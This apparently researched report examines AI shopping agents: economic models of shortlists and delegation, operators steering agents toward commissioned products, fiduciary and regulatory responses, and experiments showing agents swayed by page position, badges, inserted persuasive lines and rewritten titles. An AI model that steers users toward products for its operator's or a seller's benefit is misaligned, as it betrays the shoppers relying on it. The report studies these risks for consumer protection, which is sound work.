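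Without AI, lamp A costs $30 more than C and has 50 more points of quality, so each extra point costs 60 cents. The prices differ by a larger percentage than the qualities do, so price stands out, and the shopper values a point at 63 cents instead of 90. That is still slightly more than the 60 cents it costs, so the shopper buys A.

The shortlist accurately shows the shopper A, which is still the best lamp for them, and B, the second best. A has also become cheaper, but it now costs $30.48 more than B for only 45 extra points, or about 68 cents a point. The shopper still treats a point as worth 63 cents, so they switch to B and end up $2.54 worse off than they were without any AI. Guo and colleagues call this the alignment paradox.

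In this example, the paradox affects about 5.5% of shoppers, those who value a point at between 86 and 97 cents. The average shopper gains more than $7, mostly because competition from B pushes prices down. Someone who checked only the accuracy of the ranking would miss the shoppers who lose, but the paradox doesn't show that shortlists are bad for people in general.

### When full delegation avoids the paradox

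An AI that makes the choice itself counts each point at the full 90 cents and picks A, so it avoids the paradox as long as prices stay the same. More generally, Guo and colleagues note that the shopper's original purchase is still available, so an agent that maximises true utility can't do worse than that purchase if prices don't change.

Sellers then change their prices. Biased shoppers undervalue quality, which limits what the maker of A can charge. The agent gives quality its full weight, so A's price rises to $46.46. At that price, each extra point A offers over B costs about 97 cents, so the agent correctly picks B for a shopper who values a point at 90 cents. That shopper ends up worse off than with the shortlist or without AI. The same is true of everyone else who would have bought A without AI, about 57% of all shoppers. Shoppers still gain 13 cents on average, because the cheap lamps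 are now much cheaper.

Delegation is safe for every shopper if it lowers the prices of both products the store carries. In this example, delegation would lower both prices if B had more than about 63 points of quality instead of 55, because B would then compete more closely with A.

A perfectly accurate agent may not be the best kind for shoppers as a group. If the agent in the example undervalued quality by 30% for everyone, sellers would charge the same low prices as they do with the shortlist, and shoppers would buy the same lamps. The average gain would be $71.74 instead of $64.21. Hadfield and Koh argue more generally in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that systematic distortions in AI choices can improve consumer welfare, even after counting the AI's mistakes. Errors help shoppers in this way only if they lead sellers to cut prices. An agent that overvalued bought ratings, for example,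 would reward the sellers who bought them.

### What the agent has to know

The optimistic result for delegation depends on the agent having access to true utility. In the model, the AI has information on the whole market, including the quality of every product, and on exactly what quality is worth to each shopper. Under these assumptions, neither an incomplete list nor a poor proxy can leave the shopper worse off.

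A fairly small error by the agent would bring back the shopper's loss. At the shortlist's prices, an agent would pick B for this shopper if it put B's quality at 67 points instead of 55, or if it thought the shopper valued quality a quarter less than they do. The shopper would again get $47.46, this time because of the agent's mistake rather than their own. Guo and colleagues leave imperfect knowledge of preferences to future work.

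The search-cost calculation makes a similar assumption, that each look reveals what a lamp is worth. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent might help someone choose a restaurant. It might automate a check that would otherwise take a phone call, which makes search easier, or it might discover a mismatch that would otherwise emerge only when the food arrives, which makes search more informative. For lamps, comparing the star ratings of 100 instead of five only makes search easier, while finding the thirty complaints about a sagging arm makes it more informative and does more to address the worry about proxies.

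Easier search alone can help or harm shoppers. In the earlier illustration, comparing 100 listings instead of five led to a better lamp when all ratings were honest and a worse one when 2% were bought. Easier search doesn't establish that an agent has the information to spot bought ratings, though an optimist can fairly argue that a good agent would learn to spot them.

Learning what the shopper wants is hard too. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house with buying one. An agent selling a house mainly needs to know how the owner weighs price against speed, but dozens of things matter to a buyer, and small errors in describing them can add up. They expect people to adopt agents sooner where preferences are simple. Preferences about paper towels are presumably simpler than preferences about a lamp for a particular desk.

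### Which shopper to compare with

Much of this argument depends on what agents are compared with. There is a strong case for comparing them with ordinary shoppers, because someone deciding whether to use an agent would otherwise do the job themselves, and neither option offers perfect choice. An agent that gets a fifth of the possible gain from choosing well is a poor optimiser, but it is still a good purchase if its owner would have got a tenth.

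However, shoppers know things about their desks, eyes and budgets that they never type into a request, so a test that gives both sides the same written brief favours the agent. People's mistakes also vary, while an agent with millions of users may repeat one mistake millions of times, so sellers have more to gain from exploiting it. The lamp example also shows that an agent can choose better than shoppers at today's prices and still leave most of them worse off once sellers respond. A fair comparison would therefore need to cover purchases that people have lived with for a while and what happened to prices.

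If optimists are right, agents given the same vague request and the same store as ordinary people should buy products that serve their owners better, or about as well for less effort. This advantage should grow with the number of listings. Page position, badges and uninformative advertising should also influence agents less than they influence people. People who blame the agents' objective expect the advantage to shrink as listings increase and eventually reverse, at least where some sellers cheat.

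The optimists disagree less with those who blame divided loyalty, because Shahidi and colleagues themselves warn that agents run by a shopping platform may steer people towards its interests. A complete optimist would have to hold that such agents still choose better than unaided shoppers, even when the platform earns more from one lamp than another. The slowest test of the optimists' view is to track product quality over the years. Lamp hinges should get better if agents reward quality, and worse if agents reward only what they can read in a listing.

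## The view that the fault lies in whom the agent serves

Scholars of consumer protection tend to ask who gave a shopping agent its objective before they ask how good the objective is. An agent that steers a shopper to a more expensive lamp may be doing what its operator wants. If so, a more careful definition of "good lamp" won't help, because the agent could identify the best lamp and still recommend another.

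Better knowledge of quality can even make the steering worse. Suppose an operator earns $2 when its agent sells lamp A and $3.50 when it sells lamp B. After paying, half of all shoppers come out $40 ahead with A and $30 ahead with B. The other half come out $20 ahead with A and $10 ahead with B, so A is better for everyone. Shoppers refuse any lamp that would leave them less than $15 ahead, because they can come out $15 ahead at a nearby shop.

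An agent that can't distinguish the two groups earns the most for its operator by recommending A to everyone. That brings in $2 per shopper, while recommending B would bring in $3.50 from half of them and nothing from the rest, or $1.75 on average. If the operator improves the agent until it can identify what each shopper values, it can recommend B to the shoppers who will accept it and A to the others. The operator's earnings then rise to $2.75 per shopper, and the average shopper's gain falls from $30 to $25.

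### Three parties to one purchase

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal gives a task to an agent who knows more about it and has different interests, and the principal can't fully check the work. The terms are confusing here because the "agent" with its own interests is the operator, whose training and instructions the software carries out.

The third party, the seller, wants its own lamp sold and can pay the operator a commission or an advertising fee to help. The operator then answers to two parties who want different things, and often only the seller is paying. When a store runs the agent, as Amazon and Walmart do, the operator and seller can be the same company. There may then be no payment to disclose, but a higher margin on the store's own brand creates the same incentive.

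Sellers may also want information. An agent that knows a shopper's budget could help a store charge that shopper more, a practice called surveillance pricing. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* calls agents a "dream scenario" for this practice because they get more data and trust but bear less responsibility. A shopper might get the best lamp in the store and still lose most of the benefit by paying a higher price.

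*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, by the philosopher Lange (2026), draws on work by Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, who treat alignment as a matter between four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. One of the failures they identify is a system that advances the developer's interests at the user's expense, which they say standard accounts of the alignment problem have tended to leave out.

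### What a duty of loyalty would demand

The law already holds some people who exercise judgment on someone else's behalf to stricter duties than an ordinary seller. These people are called fiduciaries, and trustees are the standard example. The duty of loyalty requires a fiduciary to act in the other person's interests and not to put their own or a third party's first.

Lange argues that companies behind AI assistants can also owe users a fiduciary duty, because they control how the assistant behaves, users can't check whether it works in their interests, and users come to rely on it over time. Lange also requires an undertaking, express or implied, to act for the other person, since an employer has discretion over matters central to an employee's life without being a fiduciary. A company can give this undertaking by designing an assistant that presents itself as being on the user's side.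 Fiduciary law typically holds people to such undertakings even where the contract disclaims them.

A single search through a store's chatbot probably wouldn't meet this test. On Lange's account, a general assistant would meet it if someone had used it for months, customised it and trusted it with personal information. That plausibly covers a personal agent that also does the shopping. It's less clear that buying a desk lamp involves an interest central to anyone's welfare, though a household's whole spending surely does. If one company trains the agent and another runs it, the duties fall on whoever controls the relevant decisions.

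The argument's most distinctive claim is that a conflict of interest breaches loyalty even when no harm follows. Lange compares the operator to a trustee who puts trust money into a venture from which she personally profits. The trustee is in breach even if the venture does well, because she decided on the wrong basis. Likewise, an operator that let commissions shape its agent's ranking would be in breach even if the agent happened to recommend the best lamp. The rule is this strict because the shopper can't tell a lucky recommendation from an honest one. It is also practical, since a court could find a breach without first working out which lamp was better.

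Loyalty, as Lange describes it, allows a company to make money and consider commercial factors, provided it doesn't put its own interests ahead of users' interests. If a conflict arises, the company must eliminate it where it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict so that the competing interest no longer shapes its judgment. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity.

An operator could eliminate the conflict over commissions by charging shoppers a flat fee and taking nothing from sellers. Or it could try to neutralise the conflict by keeping commission data away from the people and systems that rank products. Lange proposes a similar separation between teams responsible for engagement and those responsible for design. Lange also proposes independent reviews of training, records of the reasons for decisions, and named people who are accountable for those decisions.

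A commercial interest is harder to neutralise if it has entered the training. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, so someone can remove the commission and keep the advice. Lange thinks that commercial assistants often lack this separation, because the measure of engagement that earns the company money is closely tied to what the assistant learns to optimise. The interest is easier to remove from a shopping agent that merely reads a commission table than from one that has learned from millions of past sales which recommendations bring in revenue.

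This theory has rivals even among people who accept fiduciary duties. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel hold that such duties are default contract terms, which both sides would have agreed to if they had bargained. On that view, a shopper could knowingly accept some steering in return for a free shopping agent. In the two-lamp example, the average shopper still comes out $25 ahead, which is better than buying from the shop down the road, so accepting the steering might be sensible. Lange doesn't try to settle the dispute but holds that the duties go beyond the terms the parties actually signed.

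### What UK regulators require

UK consumer law already applies to shopping agents. A business is responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed the agent, according to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). The Authority can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. One example in the document is a service whose agent finds the cheapest deals for customers. The service should disclose how much of the market the agent has searched, how it ranks the results and what links it has with suppliers.

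That example permits links with suppliers as long as the customer knows about them, so it falls well short of a trustee's duty. The CMA goes further in *Agentic AI and consumers*. It warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and considers steering likely to be unlawful if it harms consumers' economic interests, whereas Lange's rule does not depend on harm.

In a statement on the launch of Meta's Muse on November 24, 2026, the CMA (2026) told suppliers to put their customers' interests "at the heart of design". It had spent several weeks in talks with Meta, which changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer. The CMA will keep reviewing how Muse works in practice. Much of its advice to shoppers is about permissions. For example, it advises them to start with the most limited mode and check what the agent may do without asking. Those settings protect shoppers from purchases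 they didn't want, but do little about a biased recommendation that they willingly approve.

The CMA and three other UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commission and Ofcom, set out how existing law applies to personal agents in *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), published on October 30 through their joint forum, the DRCF. On November 16 they wrote to ministers with their expectations of firms launching such products (DRCF, 2026). *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that engagement by firms "has not been consistently early or open". On November 30 the Financial Conduct Authority published examples of good and poor practice and called for clear limits on what agents may do (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

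Competition law can also be used when the operator is a very large company. *AI and Consumer Markets*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists agents that favour a dominant platform's own services as a possible abuse of dominance, and rates the risk as high. Such a case wouldn't require proof that the operator owed the shopper loyalty, but it couldn't be brought against a small operator that sold its recommendations to the highest bidder.

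### European and American rules on paid ranking

In the European Union, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans showing search results without clearly disclosing which ones are advertisements or rank higher because of a payment. Marketplaces that let people search for products from several sellers must also explain the main factors behind the ranking. The directive defines ranking broadly enough to cover different technologies, so a chatbot's ordered list of lamps probably counts. An agent that silently buys one lamp is less clearly covered, because it never shows the shopper any results.

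The European Commission's *Making your online experience fairer* (2026) announced the proposed Digital Fairness Act on November 11. The act would replace the directive with a regulation that carries over its rules and applies directly in every member state. It would also ban online interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers. The Commission itself could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some infringements, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The new ban would cover any trader with an online interface, while the existing one in the Digital Services Act covers only online platforms. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree to the proposal, and the rules would apply a year after entering into force.

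Commentators disagree about how much the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act would do about shopping agents. *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* (Dolejš, 2026) lists them among the things the proposal regulates. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open question whether the proposal protects consumers well where AI agents are involved. Some of the proposal's more specific rules seem not to cover them. Influencers would have to label each paid recommendation as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", but the proposal defines influencers by their popularity with an audience. The limits on personalised pricing protect only minors and vulnerable consumers, so they would not protect most shoppers if an agent revealed their budget.

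American law relies on the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices in Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act. In 2013 FTC staff sent letters warning search engine companies that failing to distinguish paid results from ordinary ones could be deceptive, since people expect relevance rather than payment to decide the order. The FTC's endorsement guides also call for disclosure of any connection between an endorser and a seller that the audience wouldn't expect. The letters and the guides predate agents that can pay for things, and neither has the force of a statute. An operator that claimed to give neutral advice while hiding a sales commission would still be taking an obvious legal risk.

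### Disclosure when nobody is reading

Rules on paid ranking let an operator serve sellers as long as it tells the shopper. Bartholomew and Becher argue in The Regulatory Review that such consumer law assumes a person is deliberating somewhere in the transaction. If the agent compares and buys the products, the shopper may never see the label on a sponsored lamp.

They nevertheless propose more disclosure, through "algorithmic nutrition labels" for the agents themselves. A label would list the sources an agent consults, any affiliated sellers it favours and how it weights its recommendations. The proposal has some merit, because a shopper would read the label only once, when choosing an agent, and independent auditors would verify it. But an agent's preferences can't simply be read from the weights of a trained model, so even an honest operator may not know how much its agent favours any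 seller.

Bartholomew and Becher also propose making it easier to leave an agent. Shoppers could take their preferences and purchase history to a competing agent, and every agent would have an off button for purchases that matter personally, such as gifts or boycotts. They also want any new law to expire unless legislators renew it. The off button reflects their view that serving a shopper means more than choosing good products. An agent trained on past purchases might keep buying what someone used to like, which they count as a loss even if every product is good.

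### Enforcing loyalty without a measure of it

Critics reply that a duty of loyalty is hard to enforce when nobody can measure loyalty. A recommendation for lamp B looks the same whether the agent made it for the commission or for the lamp's strong hinge. Lina Khan and David Pozen, criticizing earlier proposals to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries, also doubted that such duties could work at scale or resolve a conflict built into the business. They feared that the fiduciary label would displace stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting the theory to extended relationships and offering it alongside regulation, but concedes that companies might adopt the recommended procedures and leave the conflict intact.

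An auditor can partly measure how commissions affect the agent's choices without knowing which lamp is better. The auditor can give the agent the same thousand requests twice, once with commissions visible and once with them hidden, and check whether its choices differ by more than chance would explain. If the agent picks lamp B 20% of the time without commissions and 35% with them, the commissions have changed at least 15% of its choices. But this test fails if the agent learned to favour profitable products during training, since hiding the commissions doesn't remove that bias. The auditor would then need a comparable agent trained without the sales data, and probably only the operator could supply one.

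Regulators also have limited capacity. Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, reports that the CMA opened 20 investigations in the first 18 months of its new consumer powers. Between April and October 2026 it settled seven cases and imposed fines of over £11.8 million. That is a respectable start, but the investigations cover businesses ranging from airlines to a driving school, and auditing the training of every shopping agent would be a different kind of work.

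### A loyal agent with a poor proxy

People who blame the objective reply that a perfectly loyal agent can still buy a bad lamp. In the earlier illustration, where 2% of ratings were bought, an agent that nobody had paid chose the top-rated of 100 listings and did worse than one that picked at random.

The earlier account of the shopper's loss extends easily to cover both faults. Let H be the product the agent would have picked from the store's list S if it had used its usual proxy and ignored the operator's interests. The loss at the point of choice is then

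U(best in S) − U(chosen) = [U(best in S) − U(H)] + [U(H) − U(chosen)]

The first bracket is the loss from the proxy and the second is the loss from steering. In the earlier example, the best lamp in the list scored 80 and the agent's pick scored 72, so the shopper lost 8 points to the proxy. If a commission moves the choice to a lamp that scores 65, the shopper loses another 7 points to steering. Enforcing loyalty would recover those 7 points, but not the 8 lost to the proxy or the 10 lost because the store's list omitted the best lamp on the market.

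Steering can also help the shopper by accident. If the top-rated lamp is a bad product with paid reviews, a commission might push the agent towards a better one, and the second bracket would be negative. The operator would still be at fault under Lange's rule, but a regulator who has to prove harm would have no case.

Fiduciary theory does address bad proxies, under the separate duty of care, which requires competent and informed judgment. Lange treats reliance on satisfaction scores as a failure of care at first, and as disloyalty if a company knows the scores mislead but leaves them uncorrected because fixing them would reduce engagement. An operator that could discover its agent was buying lamps with fake ratings, but chose not to look, would breach the duty of care whatever its business model. But the duty requires only reasonable efforts to find problems, and those may not reveal in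 time that a hinge fails after two years.

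## What agents buy when told only to find a good product

Knowing what an agent buys without commissions or bad training helps researchers judge whether these distort its choices. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this with mock shops. They give an AI model a vague goal, such as finding a good product, change the listings at random and record what it picks.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed of these tests. Its mock shop, ACES, shows an agent eight real Amazon listings for one type of product, in two rows of four. There are eight product types, including office lamps, staplers and toothpaste. The researchers ask the agent for "a good" one, explain that the shopper has given no particular requirements, and tell it to use its best judgement about what would suit a typical person. The agent sees a screenshot of the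 page, explains its reasoning and puts one product in the basket. It can't open a product page or read the reviews.

The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each type of product. In each version, they shuffled the products' positions, randomly changed their prices, star ratings and review counts, and randomly assigned three labels: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and a warning that only a few were left. For example, a lamp with 4.5 stars might appear with anything from 4.1 to 4.9. Because the labels were assigned at random, any extra sales of lamps with a label came from the label.

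The detailed results cover Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all used without extended reasoning and all now superseded. The same team, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, later tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which have also been superseded. Their poster on that work, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, reports effects in the same directions.

### What a tenth of a star is worth

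Allouah and colleagues describe the agents' choices with a conditional logit, a standard model in economics. It gives every product on the page a score:

score = position + badges + a × ln(price) + b × stars + c × ln(reviews) + the product's own appeal

The last term covers whatever stays the same from trial to trial, such as the brand, title and photo. The chance that the agent picks a product is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all eight products.

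If Claude Sonnet 4 picks a lamp 10% of the time, the lamp's odds are 1 to 9, or 0.111. The estimate of b for this model is 4.913, so an extra 0.1 stars adds 0.49 to the lamp's score and multiplies its odds by about 1.63. That raises the odds to 0.182, a 15.4% chance. The same increase in stars would raise a 10% chance to 20.3% with GPT-4.1 and 16.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The table shows how other changes affect a lamp that starts at 10%. The figures for stars and badges come directly from the researchers, and the rest are calculated from their estimates.

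| Change to the lamp's listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price cut by 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| 0.1 more stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

All three models prefer cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products, as most people would. Surprisingly, an extra tenth of a star improves a $40 lamp's chance of being chosen more than taking $4 off the price. Allouah and colleagues calculate that a seller whose product gained 0.1 stars could raise its price by 35% with Claude, 67% with GPT-4.1 and 28% with Gemini without losing any sales. For a product that gained the "Overall Pick" badge, the possible increases are 92%, 65% and 138%.

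These weights can be applied to the two lamps from the start of the report. Lamp A has more stars, 40 times as many reviews and a store badge. Lamp B costs $5 more but has the better joint. If the two are otherwise alike and equally well placed, Claude Sonnet 4 would favour A by about 43 to 1, and the other two models would favour it by well over 100 to 1. To get even odds from Claude, the seller of B would have to cut its price from $44 to about $4.30. These figures extrapolate from the experiment, which rarely changed a review count by anything like a factor of 40, but they give an idea of how little a better joint would affect the choice if the listing doesn't mention it.

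The agents mark down sponsored products, but sellers usually pay for sponsorship to get a better position, which can offset the penalty. A lamp with a 10% chance of being chosen in the bottom row would have about a 25% chance with Claude if its seller paid for a place in the top row, even after the penalty for the label. With Gemini, it would gain almost nothing.

### The place on the page

Position effects are the clearest sign in ACES that agents choose for reasons unrelated to the product. If all eight lamps on the page were identical, an agent with no position preference would pick each one 12.5% of the time. The researchers estimate that GPT-4.1 would pick the top-left lamp about 37% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 would most often pick the second lamp in the top row (27%), and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third (20%). For Claude, a place in the top row rather than the bottom is worth as much to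 a product as an extra quarter of a star in its rating.

Shops usually put relevant and popular products near the top, so favouring the top row may be a reasonable habit, though shuffling the page made it useless in this experiment. But no shop's ranking could justify all of the agents' column preferences, since GPT-4.1 strongly favours the first column, Claude favours the middle two and Gemini leans towards the right.

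The effect doesn't depend on how the models read images, either. Allouah and colleagues gave the same models a list of product data without images, much as a shop might send it to an agent directly. Claude picked a product about seven times as often in first place as in eighth. GPT-4.1 also favoured first place, and Gemini favoured third. Badges mattered even more without images. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a 10% chance of being picked to 58% with Claude, 56% with GPT-4.1 and 73% with Gemini.

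Telling the agents to ignore position mostly failed. With the screenshot, the instruction made no statistically significant difference to the position effects of Claude or GPT-4.1. Gemini's preference for the top row weakened, but its preference for the third column grew. Adding one sentence saying that the user was price sensitive had much more effect. Claude's weight on price more than tripled and GPT-4.1's rose almost sixfold, while the "Overall Pick" badge no longer affected either model's choices. Some position effect still remained. So the agents can change what they look for when told something about the shopper, but they can't reliably ignore position when told to.

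Position affects human shoppers too, but ACES didn't test any humans. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared five models over 7,000 shopping sessions with field data on people. The agents looked at more products than people do. Like people, they were less likely to inspect listings further down, but the drop was smaller. They were least likely to inspect listings in the middle, a pattern that people didn't show. This is fairly good news for the optimists, who expect agents to search more widely than a tired shopper, although inspecting a product is only the first step towards choosing it.

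The order in which proposals arrive can also matter. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market from Microsoft Research, AI agents act for both customers and businesses. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) reports that the customers' agents were so biased towards the first proposal they received that answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. Two of the Magentic Marketplace researchers, David Rothschild and Markus Mobius, predicted in *The Agentic Economy* that attention would matter less once agents did the shopping, but in this simulated market businesses still benefited from getting an agent's attention first.

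### When there is a right answer

ACES has no way to determine which of eight different lamps is best, so the researchers also ran trials in which all eight listings were identical except that one was cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. In these trials, an agent that picks any other listing has made a mistake.

When one listing was 1% cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it 9% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 1% and Claude Sonnet 4 0.5%. With a 10% discount, all three almost always chose it. When one listing was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 29% of trials, GPT-4.1 in 15% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in none. An agent picking at random would fail 87.5% of the time, so all three did far better than chance. The older GPT-4o failed in 72% of the rating trials, which is much closer to chance.

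Newer models did better overall, but Claude Sonnet 3.7's successor did worse on this test than Sonnet 3.7, which had missed the better-rated listing only 7% of the time.

The agents often made mistakes because they hadn't noticed the difference. Sometimes they gave odd explanations, saying they had noticed the better offer but rejected it because they preferred the "standard" price or suspected a display error or an outdated listing. Such suspicion could help an agent avoid counterfeits in a real shop, but it makes less sense for a 1% discount.

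Most of these mistakes would cost a shopper very little. GPT-4.1 missed a 1% discount about one time in eleven, and each miss would cost 40 cents on a $40 lamp.

### Updates and rewritten listings

An update to an AI model can change a shop's sales even when its products, prices and ratings stay the same. While Allouah and colleagues were writing up their work, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, and the researchers ran the same trials again. The most popular office lamp changed from Torchstar to Sunmory. One Fitbit watch's share of purchases fell by 25 percentage points, and a Kenmore washing machine's fell by 26. The preview version had slightly favoured products in the bottom row, whereas the official release favoured those in the top row.

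The models also disagree with each other. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire in 45% of trials for a fitness watch, while the other two chose it about 25% of the time. No model ever picked certain staplers. In their December 2025 revision, Allouah and colleagues stress that agents often concentrate demand on a few products and ignore others entirely. If the lamps and the typical shopper stay the same, it is hard to see how an update to Gemini could change which lamp is best for that shopper. At least one version must therefore have been choosing a lamp that was no better than another on the page, and possibly worse, though the experiment can't show which version.

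Sellers can exploit these preferences just by rewording a product's title. The researchers picked one product at random in each category and asked GPT-4.1 to act for its seller. They gave it the page, the product's features and the sales of competing products, and it suggested a new title. They instructed it not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. They then ran the same 200 trials with only the title changed.

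In 18 of the 24 combinations of product and buying agent, the new title made no statistically significant difference. In the other six it produced large gains in share, including 16 percentage points for an office lamp with GPT-4.1. The largest gain with GPT-4.1 was 22 points, for a mousepad whose new title put "Large PU Leather Desk Pad" and "Non-Slip Waterproof" at the front. The same mousepad gained only 5 points with Claude and 2 with Gemini. Across all products, the new titles raised share by an average of 3 to 6 points, depending on the buyer.

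The mousepad itself did not change, so the extra sales are not evidence that it was a better product. Still, the manipulation is mild, because a clear title that lists true features also helps human shoppers. The test covers only one attempt by one seller, and much of the advantage might disappear if every seller rewrote its titles this way.

### Stars first, then price, then persuasion

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, ABxLab, that measured how agents rank conflicting proxies. The researchers tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials. In each trial, the agent got two product pages from the same category in separate browser tabs, decided which product was better and added it to the cart. In some trials, the researchers inserted a line of text below one product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" or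 a statement that it was the top pick of the review site Wirecutter.

Ratings had the largest effect. In 14 of the 17 models, the higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by 34 to 81 percentage points. The effect was smaller in GPT-4o Mini. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 Nano showed no clear effect because they mostly chose by the order in which products appeared. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always picked the first product shown.

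The researchers then chose pairs of products with equal ratings, and price had a much larger effect. With GPT-5, the advantage of being cheaper rose from 25 points to 76. When they made the prices equal as well, the inserted sentences became decisive for many models. A sentence that had shifted GPT-5's choices by 13 points now shifted them by 53 on average. So the agents seem to use these proxies in order, relying on each mainly when the one before it hasn't decided the choice. They also seem to register mainly which product is ahead, and the size of the difference had surprisingly little effect. Doubling the price of one product relative to the other only modestly changed how often agents chose the cheaper one. A lead of a whole star rarely produced a clear preference either, except with Claude Sonnet 4.

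Thirty people recruited online were given the same choices as the agents, 50 each. For them a higher rating added 5 points, a lower price 9, being seen first 4, and an inserted sentence 10. Only the effect of the inserted sentence was statistically distinguishable from zero. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents' choices are strongly biased and more easily swayed than people's. This goes against the optimists' prediction that badges and persuasion would influence agents less than people.

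The agents' reactions are not necessarily "biased". A recommendation from Wirecutter is useful information if it is true, and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" halves the price of each item for someone who wants two. An agent with no other basis for choosing between two lamps should consider such cues. The 30 people are also not a very good standard, because they weren't spending their own money, and shoppers who barely respond to price or ratings may not be paying much attention. The comparison shows that agents react more strongly and predictably than these people did, which makes the agents easier to steer, but it doesn't show which group bought better products.

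Cherep and colleagues also gave six of the models a one-line profile of the user. When the profile said that the user didn't trust experts' recommendations, the inserted sentences lost nearly all their influence. When it said that the user highly valued them, the agents followed the sentences almost every time and largely ignored price and ratings. Mentioning a tight budget or a liking for highly rated products had a similar effect. The agents evidently use what they are told about the user, but they treat a mild preference as a rule, even though a shopper on a tight budget probably still cares whether the product works.

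GPT-5 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-Mini relied on ratings at least as heavily as most of the other 14 models. All 17 models are from 2025 or earlier.

### The same request with a different model

Kireyev tested 28 models, including the more recent GPT-5.4 family, on booking a hotel room, a task similar to choosing a product. Each task lists two or three hotels with their prices, star ratings, guest reviews and amenities, and the agent picks one for a single night. The shopper states no preferences. The 3,600 tasks draw on 179 real hotels in New York City, and every model did each task with the hotels in two different orders.

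Five of the models, all small ones with publicly available weights, chose the first hotel listed between 88% and 100% of the time, regardless of which hotel it was. Anyone who controlled the order of the list could therefore largely determine what these models booked. The other 23 models responded to what was in the listings, though two of them hardly reacted to price.

The 23 models differed widely in how they weighed price against quality. In one task, a three-star hotel near Times Square cost $148 a night and had a guest score of 8.0 out of 10, while a four-star hotel nearby cost $281 and scored 8.2. GPT-5.4 chose the three-star hotel, and Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, chose the four-star one.

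Kireyev turns such choices into a dollar value for one extra point of guest score at a price of $250 a night:

value of one point = (weight on guest score ÷ weight on the logarithm of price) × $250

A model that chooses very consistently gets large weights on everything. Dividing one weight by the other removes this effect and leaves the trade-off between quality and price. Among the 20 models with reliable estimates, one point was worth from $68 to $1,071, with a median of $269. Published studies of human travellers mostly put it between $2 and $61, although they measure it in different ways.

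These amounts depend a lot on how the question is asked. When Kireyev asked Phi-4 Mini to reason before answering, the value it placed on a point dropped from $1,020 to $147. Adding a brief description of the client raised another model's value from $70 to $215. The models' ranking was more stable than the dollar figures. The differences in valuation also affect what the models spend. On identical two-hotel tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393.

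More capable models chose more consistently, but Kireyev found no reliable link between capability and how a model trades price against quality. GPT-5.4 valued a point at $107, its Mini version at $222 and its Nano version at $500. A company that switches its agent to a cheaper version to save on computing costs might therefore book its customers into more expensive hotels. Nobody measured whether customers would like those rooms, so we don't know if they would be worse off.

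### Famous brands and invented evidence

An agent may also recognise a brand from its training, which gives it a proxy that isn't in the listing's numbers. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash by listing one real skincare brand, such as CeraVe, alongside nine made-up ones.

When all ten products had the same rating, price, number of reviews and ingredients, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. But the researchers estimated that an invented brand needed a lead of only 0.075 stars to win half of its contests against the real one. A 7% lower price or 60% more reviews had the same effect. Claude favored the real brand most strongly. With the smallest rating advantage tested, the invented brand won 22% of the time with Claude, 83% with Gemini and 92% with GPT-4o-mini. A smaller test with USB cables and batteries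 gave similar results.

Over a larger set of 14,395 trials, rating, price and reviews together explained 82.4% of the variation in how the models ranked products. Position explained 6.5% and brand 1.2%. These percentages depend partly on the experiment's design, because any factor explains more when researchers vary it more widely, so they wouldn't carry over directly to a real shop. They do fit the idea that the models use a list of proxies, with brand near the bottom as a tiebreaker. Breaking a tie by choosing the well-known brand is reasonable enough, since a brand that many people know has at least survived for a while.

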